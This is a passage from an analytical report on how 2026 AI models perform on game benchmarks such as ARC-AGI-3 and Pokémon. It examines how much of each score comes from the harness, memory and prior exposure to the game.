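|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores and later dates come from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports the last three scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, using results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

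Even this setup changed a little. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.8's run of 55 games exceeded the $10,000 testing limit. Around the same time, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite models to pass notes to themselves. The limit had clearly been dropped by September, since GPT-6 Astra's runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000 each. Both changes may have helped later models, but hardly enough to explain a rise in scores from 1.5% to 81.2%. Changing the harness matters much more, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between turns.

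A model's score also depends on how much it reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six settings, from 62.7% at the highest effort to 17.5% at "low". With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2%, about twice its score at "low", and ARC Prize does not explain why. The highest setting also cost the least of the six, perhaps because a model that plans well needs fewer turns.

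The mid-year jump is harder to interpret because the scoring rule squares efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% could come from finishing many levels slowly or a few efficiently. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for later models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten, so much of its gain probably came from those games.

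Most models have not made this jump. In ARC Prize's list, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score. The same three models scored 58%, 78% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2, the organisation's earlier set of fixed visual puzzles. Evidently, a model can be good at spotting a pattern when given all the examples but unable to discover one by acting.

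Open models can do much better with software built for the task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. The competition used a different set of games, so this score isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but it shows that an agent can play such games well without one of the largest commercial models.

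### How GPT-6 Astra played

The Standard harness keeps only a model's notes, so ARC Prize could see what information Astra saved. Astra wrote in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In a game with parts that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each instruction is the colour of the part to change, and the second is its new length. Other notes recorded which screen coordinates worked which control, or where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

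Earlier models did something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Writing down explicit rules may explain why these systems succeed, but a model that understands a game better will also write better notes about it. Researchers could test this by giving one model's notes to another and seeing whether the second model plays better.

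ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then two more to handle combat and moving patrols, and then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The people in the human tests didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

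With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's maker, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the designers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because they thought even a model that solved a game would need far more actions to explore it. ARC Prize now describes an almost binary pattern in which a frontier model either fails to grasp a game or plays it about as efficiently as people do. Programs that try everything still need many more actions.

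Astra needed less trial and error, but most of this advantage doesn't show in its score, because a level score stops rising once an agent uses about 13% fewer actions than the baseline. The comparison also leaves out money and thinking time. If the semi-private set still had the 55 games it had in June, the run cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing.

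In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a critic who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, welcomes the shorthand as evidence for that view but writes that nobody knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize points out that its games are closed and deterministic, so a rule that Astra has confirmed once stays true. In a game with luck or a changing opponent, such notes would be less reliable.

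### Claude Plays Pokémon

For over a year, David Hershey of Anthropic streamed successive Claude models playing Pokémon Red, a children's adventure game in which the player crosses towns and caves, trains creatures and solves simple puzzles. The streams are one of the longest records of different models playing the same game. But most models had only one long run, and Hershey often changed the harness.

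Several early models never got past Mt. Moon, a cave near the beginning of Pokémon Red. *On getting unstuck*, an essay on LessWrong, recalls a model that decided it had to let all its Pokémon faint to escape, and another that repeatedly used Dig, a move that took it back to the entrance. One model spent three days wandering around a single city. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Anthropic presented a full day of autonomous play as a sign of progress in long-term planning. Hours of play are a poor measure of long-term planning, because models could spend so long wandering in one place.

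*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, covers the next three models. Claude Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co. and about 50,000 more to get through it. It needed a key card lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless and often mistook the card for a person. A mansion with switches and barriers then took 112,000 steps, because the model couldn't work out which switch moved which barrier and kept writing down incorrect information. It then got stuck in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches.

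Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach, but this method became unworkable as the puzzles grew. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. The post attributes much of the difference to better vision. A viewer who commented on the post partly disagrees, recalling that Opus 4.6 noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration. Opus 4.6 also once wrote a note about what a switch looked like, then deleted it while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, Opus 4.6 had as much trouble with reasoning and memory as with vision.

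The step counts make Opus 4.7 look faster than it was. Its harness let it queue more button presses in one step, and another commenter suspects that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. It also had new tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, but had lost some older help, including a second Claude that criticised its play. It was also lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig, which could have undone its work in the caves. The post attributes the win to small improvements that finally added up.

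Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the sister game, Pokémon Blue, a year earlier with a more helpful harness. According to the post, a Gemini model finished it with a harness comparable to Claude's in about March 2026.

By the second half of 2026, finishing a Pokémon game no longer distinguished the leading models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* repeats Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots. According to the blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the starter program that Hershey published for the stream also reads the game's state from memory and passes it to the model as text, which is help that Fable 5 did not have.

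OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten Pokémon FireRed. The same model had just scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The greater value of persistence in Pokémon may partly explain the contrast. A Pokémon run can last for months, so a model that tries everything may eventually find a key card by chance. ARC-AGI-3 limits the number of actions, which makes this approach much less likely to work. Models' training data also includes a great deal about Pokémon, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 games were new.

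### Do models still fail to act on what they know?

BALROG (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a suite of six games and found that they could state a rule when asked but still break it in play. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, models said when asked that eating rotten food was dangerous, but ate it while playing.

The almost binary pattern in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gap between understanding a rule and following it has become small in the strongest models, at least in short puzzle games. This evidence is indirect because ARC Prize judges what a model has understood largely from its notes and its play, so a model that understood a rule but didn't follow it could easily look like one that hadn't understood it. To measure the gap properly, an evaluator would have to ask the model about the rules separately, as BALROG did.

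The problem still occurred in longer games in May 2026. Opus 4.7 had a note and a screenshot showing that a switch lay to the left of a boulder, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Newer models may do better, but a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that they do, since its levels are much shorter than a Pokémon cave.

### Do they still misremember and go round in circles?

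In 2025, Phan and colleagues found that models playing the text adventures in TextQuests made more mistakes about what they had already done as the history grew beyond 100,000 tokens. A model might act as if it had an item that it had never picked up. In *Zork I*, models gave the wrong room for a matchbook they had dropped. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just taken. They also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. The harness kept the full history in the model's input throughout, so the models failed to use information they had.

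Later models handle this better but not reliably. In Pokémon, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that let it solve the same boulder puzzles several times, and it noticed that it was stuck sooner than Opus 4.5 did. But it also changed plans too readily, often abandoning caves it could have finished. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, for example, it left to fetch an item that lights up the dark, even though its harness already marked the tiles it could walk on.

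The ARC-AGI-3 results from autumn 2026 suggest that models still have trouble with long episodes when they have to manage their own memory. Gemini 4 Argon's score roughly doubled when its maker's software took over part of that work. This failure differs from the one in TextQuests, where the record was complete, because a model that relies on notes can fail by writing down the wrong things, even if it reads its notes perfectly. Astra's precise records of positions and unfinished plans are the best sign that models can learn to avoid this, but Astra still scored much lower on the Standard harness than it did with more help.

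### Can they read the screen yet?

Poor vision explained many failures in 2025. In Orak's farming game, two leading models scored zero from screenshots alone. In 2026, Opus 4.7 still mistook a door for a conveyor belt, and didn't work out how to use its key card there until it returned later. Fable 5's screenshot-only run of FireRed is the clearest evidence that the leading models can now interpret the screen of a simple two-dimensional game well enough to finish it. ARC-AGI-3 is less useful for judging vision, because an agent can play it from the grid of cell values without an image. Strands Agents' system beat every level that way.

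Three-dimensional games were much harder for the models of spring 2026. *OmniGameArena* contains 12 new games, and for its main results the game waits for each reply, so slow responses don't explain low scores. On its 3D obstacle course, the best of 12 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, covered only 20% of the distance on average. On the 2D course, GPT-5.5 covered 47%. An agent can see a jump clearly and still misjudge it, so these scores depend on control as well as vision. Claude Opus 4.6 found 84% of the hidden triggers in a search game on a 3D map.

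Better visual recognition in one game doesn't guarantee better play in another. Opus 4.7 finally recognised the Pokémon switches, yet the older Opus 4.6 beat it in five of the seven single-player games in OmniGameArena. With only five episodes per game, some of these differences may be due to luck. The tests predate Fable 5 and Astra, so they can't show whether the weakness in 3D games lasted to the end of the year.

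### Do agents improve with practice?

In most evaluations, an agent starts every episode afresh. OmniGameArena tests whether agents get better at a game with practice, as people usually do, without any change to the model's weights. An agent plays five episodes, then the same model studies the recordings and writes about a page of advice for itself. It plays five more episodes with the advice, and the cycle continues for ten rounds. A separate model checks each draft and rejects advice that is merely a memorised map.

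The researchers tried this with four models in two games. In *LastStand*, the player stands on a platform whose tiles fall away one by one. The table shows how long each agent survived on average, as a share of the maximum time, before any practice and in its best round. The last three columns show how many percentage points the best advice added or took away in three variants that the agent hadn't practised.

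| Model | Before | Best round | Different tile order | Groups of tiles fall | Falling tiles follow the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 79% | +28 | −17 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 93% | −10 | −27 | −4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 96% | +29 | +42 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 93% | +27 | −6 | +2 |

All four models improved greatly in the game they practised. Choosing the best of ten rounds exaggerates the gain because it favours lucky rounds, but luck can't plausibly explain gains of more than 50 points. Both Opus models then lost 40 to 52 points between their best round and their last, so further revision made advice that had worked much worse.

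Results on the variants show what the agents had learned. The advice Opus and Gemini produced for themselves was mostly to find a safe tile and stand still, which works when tiles fall one at a time but fails when a whole group falls at once. GPT-5.5's advice was to move a little and then look again, which worked in both cases. Opus 4.7 did worse even when only the order of the tiles changed, so its advice may have been more specific to the practised sequence than the judge noticed.

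The other game, *SharedFloor*, has two copies of a model prepare and deliver orders together. The gains were small, between 2 and 8 percentage points in the best round, and GPT-5.5's 2 points could easily be chance. But the advice helped all four models in all three variants, which is hard to attribute to chance. The agents had learned to watch what their partner was carrying and to keep out of its way. These habits remained useful in the variants because only the positions of the workbenches changed.

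*S³Gym* (September 2026) makes practice harder by hiding the true score. The agent plays 30 practice episodes of a text game and has to estimate for itself how good each move was. After every three practice episodes, it plays three test episodes, usually under stricter rules. In Snake, for instance, hitting a wall does nothing during practice but ends the game in the test, so an agent can easily learn a bad habit.

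In seven games, the researchers gave the agent either the full record of its practice or a summary it had written itself. Neither was better in general. In a chess-like puzzle, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.02 with the full record and 0.53 with summaries, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.55 with the full record and 0.21 with summaries. In Plants vs. Zombies, GPT-5.5 averaged 44 with the full record and 34 with summaries. A summary is shorter and easier to use, but it can leave out details the agent needs in a particular position.

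In S³Gym, three of the seven models never beat their first Snake test when they had the full record, and GPT-5.5, the best Snake player on average, barely did. The benchmark's main measure of improvement adds up how far later scores rise above the first one and ignores any that fall below it. This favours a model whose first three test episodes happened to go badly, and even a model that learns nothing will show some improvement through random variation. Repeating the tests without any practice would show how much of the measured improvement comes from chance.

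Training a model on its own experience was riskier. The researchers did this for 19 rounds with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In a game of trust against various opponents, its score rose from 0 to as much as 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed at exactly 6 in every later round, which suggests that the model had settled into a single poor way of playing. In three other games, the model scored 0 throughout.

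Across all its games, S³Gym found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how accurately agents judged their own moves and how much they improved in the next test. It compared over 116,000 self-assigned scores with the true ones. In Snake and Plants vs. Zombies, agents correctly judged whether a move had earned anything about 88% of the time, though this was easier because many moves earned nothing. In the chess-like puzzle, they were right about half the time. Scores from three test episodes are too noisy to rule out a modest relationship, but these results do not support the idea that better self-assessment alone would make agents learn faster.

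## How much of a score belongs to the harness rather than the model?

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The games, model and scoring rule were the same, so most of the 37-point gap must come from the harness. The two harnesses differ mainly in what earlier information they keep available to the model.

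On each turn, Astra reasons in text the user never sees, then writes a reply containing its action. The *Standard harness* discards this hidden reasoning and keeps the reply, so Astra's reasoning carries over only if it writes notes in the reply. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that each model's maker designed for that model. For Astra, it passes the hidden reasoning to the next turn. When the conversation gets too long, it also applies *compaction*, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

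Suppose Astra presses a key and a red block slides to the wall. In its reasoning, Astra infers that the key moves the block until something stops it, and that the grey squares might be exits. Its reply mentions only how the block moves. With the Standard harness, the guess about the exits is gone on the next turn, whereas the Provider Adapter keeps it.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at the same six levels of reasoning effort.

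| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). But all six adapter scores are close to the maximum, so these games may be too easy in that setup to show what extra reasoning adds.

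The adapter changes two things, and ARC Prize did not test them separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. In the bottom row, where reasoning was turned off, the adapter still added 61.5 points. There should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain there probably came from how the adapter handles the game's history.

The same row may explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. A model that can't reason in private has to reason in its reply, and the Standard harness keeps replies. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by comparing the length and content of the replies at the two settings. To separate the effects of the adapter's two features, they would need one run with only preserved reasoning and one with only compaction.

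### What the earlier harness threw away

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. Its researchers looked at the model's attempts and found that it spent a long time on each action but made little progress. The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes.

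The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each of a frame's 4,096 cells takes at least one character, so the conversation could never hold more than 42 frames at once. A level that takes people 50 actions would not fit, and the model may also need information from earlier levels.

OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and compaction, which ARC Prize's adapter later used for Astra. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together and gives no score for either alone. It says its models use both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. It also says it trains its models to work this way, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions the model had not been trained for.

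Results from different harnesses were soon being compared directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the official harness, so the comparison can't show which model plays better.

In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin admits that her own outlet did too. Both scores come from the same games, but the harnesses were different. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's running list of results could lead readers to make the same mistake, because it puts 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming the harnesses.

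### The gap differs from model to model

Later models also gained from the adapter, but by very different amounts. Most of the scores in this table come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's test of Astra. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the running list, which doesn't name the harness. It was presumably the adapter, since Fable 5.2 got 81.2% with the Standard harness.

| Model (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
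|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking. Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the Standard harness but comes third with the adapter. The four models are within 2.5 points of each other there, so those scores hardly distinguish them. The adapter setup also differs between providers, because each supplies its own memory features.

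No single percentage of these scores belongs to the harness, because its share depends on whether we change the model or the harness first. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the Standard harness, and Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% with the adapter, a difference of 47.9 points. If we change the model first, Fable 5.2 adds 31.4 points and the adapter then adds 16.5, so the harness accounts for about a third of the difference. If we change the harness first, the adapter adds 47.7 points and Fable 5.2 then adds 0.2, so the harness accounts for nearly all of it.

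Both calculations are correct. The effects aren't additive because a better memory helps most when the model is bad at keeping its own notes, and because no model can score above 100%. We can only say how much a given harness adds for a given model on a given set of games.

### Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3

Preserved reasoning and compaction help with any long task. Other developers have built harnesses specifically for these games, and ARC Prize tested some early ones before the benchmark came out. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

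The effect of a harness varied widely between games. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the text format was not holding models back, since Opus 4.6 could play TR87 through the same interface once it had the right strategy. It also concluded that a harness's success on games its builders know does not carry over to games they don't.

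The example supports the conclusion about the format better than the conclusion about transfer. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers worked with either, so the 97.1% is a case of successful transfer. Transfer in the test was unpredictable but not absent, and that unpredictability is a good reason not to generalise from a few games.

By the summer, several teams had reported nearly perfect scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema. The model first identifies the objects in the grid and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. When a prediction fails, it revises the program. In July 2026, Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and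 Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 on every game first. Where it scored below 80, they also ran Fable 5 and kept the higher score. For the other result, they reran Sol's weak games at a higher reasoning effort. This procedure raises the total even if the second attempt is no better on average. Suppose an agent scores either 60 or 100 on a game, with equal probability. One attempt averages 80. If the evaluator repeats every 60 and keeps the better result, the final score is 60 only a quarter of the time, so the average rises to 90. The researchers disclose their rule, but their figures are not comparable with scores from one attempt per game.

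Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own software, while the model's official score is 30.16%. Outsiders can normally play only the public games, so the 99.95% almost certainly comes from those, whereas the official score comes from the semi-private set. Agno, another maker of agent software, reports 100% on the public games, but only in what it calls "warm" runs. A "cold" run with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% and completed 180 of 183 levels. If a warm agent starts with something saved from earlier play, as the name suggests, its score doesn't measure how well it handles a game on first encounter.

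Agno also lists "seeded" runs, in which a model apparently starts with material from GPT-5.6's play. Grok 4.6 scored 89.3% in a seeded run, compared with 2.1% in ARC Prize's list. The two scores probably come from different games, but the large difference suggests that much of what a strong model learns about a game can pass to a weaker one in writing. If so, the 89.3% reflects GPT-5.6's exploration as well as Grok's play.

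ARC Prize verified none of these near-perfect results. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games, but developers report the scores themselves and ARC Prize checks them only in exceptional cases. To show that a high public score can mean very little, ARC Prize released a "harness" that uses no model and gets 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made.

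It is also unclear how to translate a public score into a semi-private one. The April paper describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder and says that scores on them should be lower. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April paper's description.

The ARC Prize competition gives better evidence about transfer, because entrants cannot see the games that decide the result and their agents run without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize had already awarded the team a prize in the summer for "The Duck", an agent similar to the Duke harness. The Duck turns the game's state into Python variables, and a small open model then explores the game by writing and running code.

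Harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 can therefore work well on new games in the same format. This weakens ARC Prize's claim about transfer between games, but not its broader objection that a system prepared for ARC-AGI-3 games in general may get better at these games and at nothing else. ARC Prize calls such preparation "domain-specific overfitting". A competition made up only of ARC-AGI-3 games can't test whether a system has improved at anything else.

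### When the harness reads the screen

A harness can also do some of the visual perception for a model. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *lmgame-Bench*, had models play six video games, including Super Mario Bros., Tetris and Sokoban, with and without a harness. The share of runs that beat an agent moving at random rose from 60% without the harness to 86.7% with it. The models are now out of date, but the experiment shows how much a harness can change what a game tests.

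The perception module turns the picture on the screen into text. For Sokoban, this is a table with the position of every wall, box and target. The memory module stores recent positions and moves, and adds short reflections on what went wrong, so the model is less likely to repeat a mistake.

Without the harness, a low score in Sokoban could mean that a model couldn't plan or that it couldn't tell where the boxes were. The harness removes much of the second problem, which helps evaluators who want to study planning but hinders those who want to know whether a model can play from the screen as a person does. Random play is easy to beat, so the rise to 86.7% doesn't mean that most runs were good.

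*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* uses similar modules and compares their contributions. Memory mattered most in long puzzles, while perception mattered most in arcade games with cluttered screens. We learn more about why a harness helps by switching its parts on and off in this way than by comparing the full harness with no harness.

Models can play ARC-AGI-3 without reading an image at all, which may be one reason why memory makes so much difference there.

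### Why the Pokémon streams were not a contest

Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models played Pokémon on separate streams in 2025 with very different help, though many people treated the streams as a race. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a harness with two specialist copies of Gemini, one instructed to find routes and the other to solve boulder puzzles. Claude had no such specialist for the boulder puzzles that later held up Opus 4.6.

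The streams also used different versions of the game, and the people running them changed the harnesses during the runs, sometimes after seeing where an agent got stuck. If a developer adds a route-finder because the model keeps getting lost, later progress depends partly on the developer's diagnosis. Step counts weren't comparable either, because the number of button presses in a step varied. Joel Z, the independent engineer behind the Gemini stream, warned viewers not to treat it as a benchmark because the agents had different tools and information.

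The streams showed that a given model with a given harness could finish a game. They couldn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at Pokémon than the Claude models of the time, because nobody had run them in the same harness.

The PokéAgent Challenge of Karten and colleagues, whose battle contest appeared earlier, also has a speedrunning track meant to solve this problem. Every agent plays the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, as quickly as it can. The organisers record when it reaches milestones such as choosing its first Pokémon, crossing a forest and winning the first badge, so an agent that never finishes can still be ranked and everyone can see where a slow agent lost time.

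The organisers ask for a description of each agent on five dimensions:

- **State information** is what the agent learns about the game, for example only the screen or also facts from the game's memory.
- **Tools** are ready-made programs the agent can call, such as a route-finder.
- **Memory** is what the harness stores and returns to the model later.
- **Feedback** is outside guidance that the agent receives during the run.
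- **Fine-tuning** is any extra training of the model for the game.

Under this scheme, Gemini's helper for boulder puzzles would count as a tool, and a model that plays from screenshots alone would have little state information. Readers can use the scheme to find two agents that differ in only one respect and compare their times. But it doesn't measure how many minutes a route-finder saves, and two agents with the same entry under "memory" may have memories of very different quality.

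The winning team, Heatz, finished in just over 40 minutes, considerably slower than expert human speedrunners. Heatz used a language model mainly before the run, to write scripts for parts of the game, and then trained small neural networks that started from those scripts. This time is a good result for the combination, but it doesn't show how fast the language model would have been if it had pressed the buttons itself.

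### What should be tested?

ARC Prize originally wanted its official leaderboard to use no harness. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a truly general system would not need task-specific outside help, and that a score should not measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the software. As this report uses the term, even this setup had a harness, because something had to turn the frames into text, word the instructions and select what to delete. OpenAI's experiment showed that these seemingly neutral choices could cut a model's score by almost two thirds.

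In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, still ruled out harnesses that developers make for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He also acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could create "a potential parity issue". From September, ARC Prize reported results from the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter side by side, and in its testing policy it now treats them as answers to different questions.

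A minimal common harness is the best basis for comparing models with each other or over time. It supports a claim such as "Fable 5.2 played better than GPT-6.2 Astra when both had to keep their own notes". Deciding what to write down is a skill, and a model that lacks it will have trouble in any job too long for it to remember. But the claim should include the condition about notes, because the models' ranking changes with the harness.

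A common interface may also suit one provider better than another. After OpenAI published its results, people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had. The Standard harness also doesn't isolate the model completely. ARC Prize gives the models no tools, but it can't see what a company's servers do before they return an answer.

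The harness also complicates the comparison with people. The people who set the human baseline had no notepad, but they remembered what they had thought a minute earlier. A model in the Standard harness has a notepad but loses its private reasoning after every turn. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning, so it is closer to the human test in this respect, although a model's exact record of its reasoning is probably better than a person's memory.

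Testing each model with its provider's best general settings gives evidence of the performance customers can get. A company using GPT-6 Astra for long tasks has little reason to turn off the model's memory, so 99.9% is a better guide to what the company can expect than 62.7%, at least for closed puzzle games like these. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort. The result does not show that the model alone is better than a rival, since a provider can raise its score by improving either the model or the software around it.

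What counts as harness and what counts as model also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in April that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first got from models with special prompts and OpenAI later built into o1. If compaction becomes a standard part of every model, an evaluator who removes it may be testing a version that nobody uses.

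In a competition, it makes more sense to treat the whole system as what is being tested. Besides the rule files mentioned earlier, Frieder's agent combines a compressed open model, an existing agent program from OpenAI, and changes that let several sessions share one graphics card. One version switches to a differently trained copy of the model after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many parts working together rather than to any one of them. The agent's 75.56% is therefore the score of the complete system, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the score of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model inside.

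Sometimes the model builds part of the system itself. In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra wrote its own tools, whereas a specialised harness may supply them in advance. An agent with supplied tools might finish the same maze as fast as Astra, but only Astra's run shows that the model could work out which tools it needed. Some credit for Astra's score still belongs to PRO-LONG, because the harness gave it a place to run code.

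To separate the harness's contribution to a score from the model's, an evaluator has to run several models in several harnesses and change one feature at a time. This multiplies the already high cost of a single run. A cheaper approach would be to run the full comparison on a few games and use only the two main harnesses for the rest. Because results on TR87 and BP35 were uneven, the evaluator would have to choose those few games carefully.

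## Has the model met the game before?

An agent that walks straight to the exit of a maze may have worked out the route from what it could see, or its model may have been trained on a description of the maze. The score is the same either way. *Contamination* is the presence of a test, its solutions or close copies of it in a model's training data. Walkthroughs, wikis and recordings of almost every popular game are online, so evaluators who use these games usually have to assume some exposure and ask how it affects the score.

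### Four kinds of exposure

A model may have encountered a game's solution, its rules, its look, or many other games of the same kind before. The table uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban as an example.

| What the model has met | Example from Sokoban | What a high score may no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | The winning moves for this level | That the agent can plan |
| The rules | Players can push boxes but not pull them | That the agent can discover rules |
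| The look | Pictures of the boxes and targets | That the agent can interpret an unfamiliar screen |
| Similar games | Thousands of generated levels | That the agent can handle a new kind of problem |

Whether exposure matters depends on what the test is for. Knowing the rules of Sokoban in advance gives a model little advantage if the prompt states them, but knowing the rules of the games in ARC-AGI-3 would ruin the test, because the agent is supposed to discover them. The look of a game matters mainly because a model that recognises the game, for example from a screenshot of Super Mario, can also recall how it works.

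An experiment in *FlashAdventure*, the set of browser games, suggests how much a solution can help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a Sherlock Holmes mystery and reached one milestone in 1,000 turns. With hints from a walkthrough, it reached all of them in 758. In a game about escaping from a computer office, the agent got a hint every 50 turns but never reached the first milestone, because it couldn't match a pattern of books to a pattern on a computer as the hints instructed. A solution remembered from training would probably help less than one in the prompt, since the memory may be vague or wrong.

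### What do models remember?

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), the suite of six video games from the previous section, also tests visual memory. The researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level of Super Mario Bros. and asked six models to restore the order, 15 times each. The most accurate model, o3, scored 31%, compared with 9% for random ordering. Models that did better on this test tended to rank higher in play, but the correlation of 0.71 was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The researchers conclude that visual memory was not a major factor in the rankings.

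The experiment is too small to settle this. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A model that is good at interpreting images could also restore the order without remembering the game, because the scenery scrolls past as Mario runs to the right.

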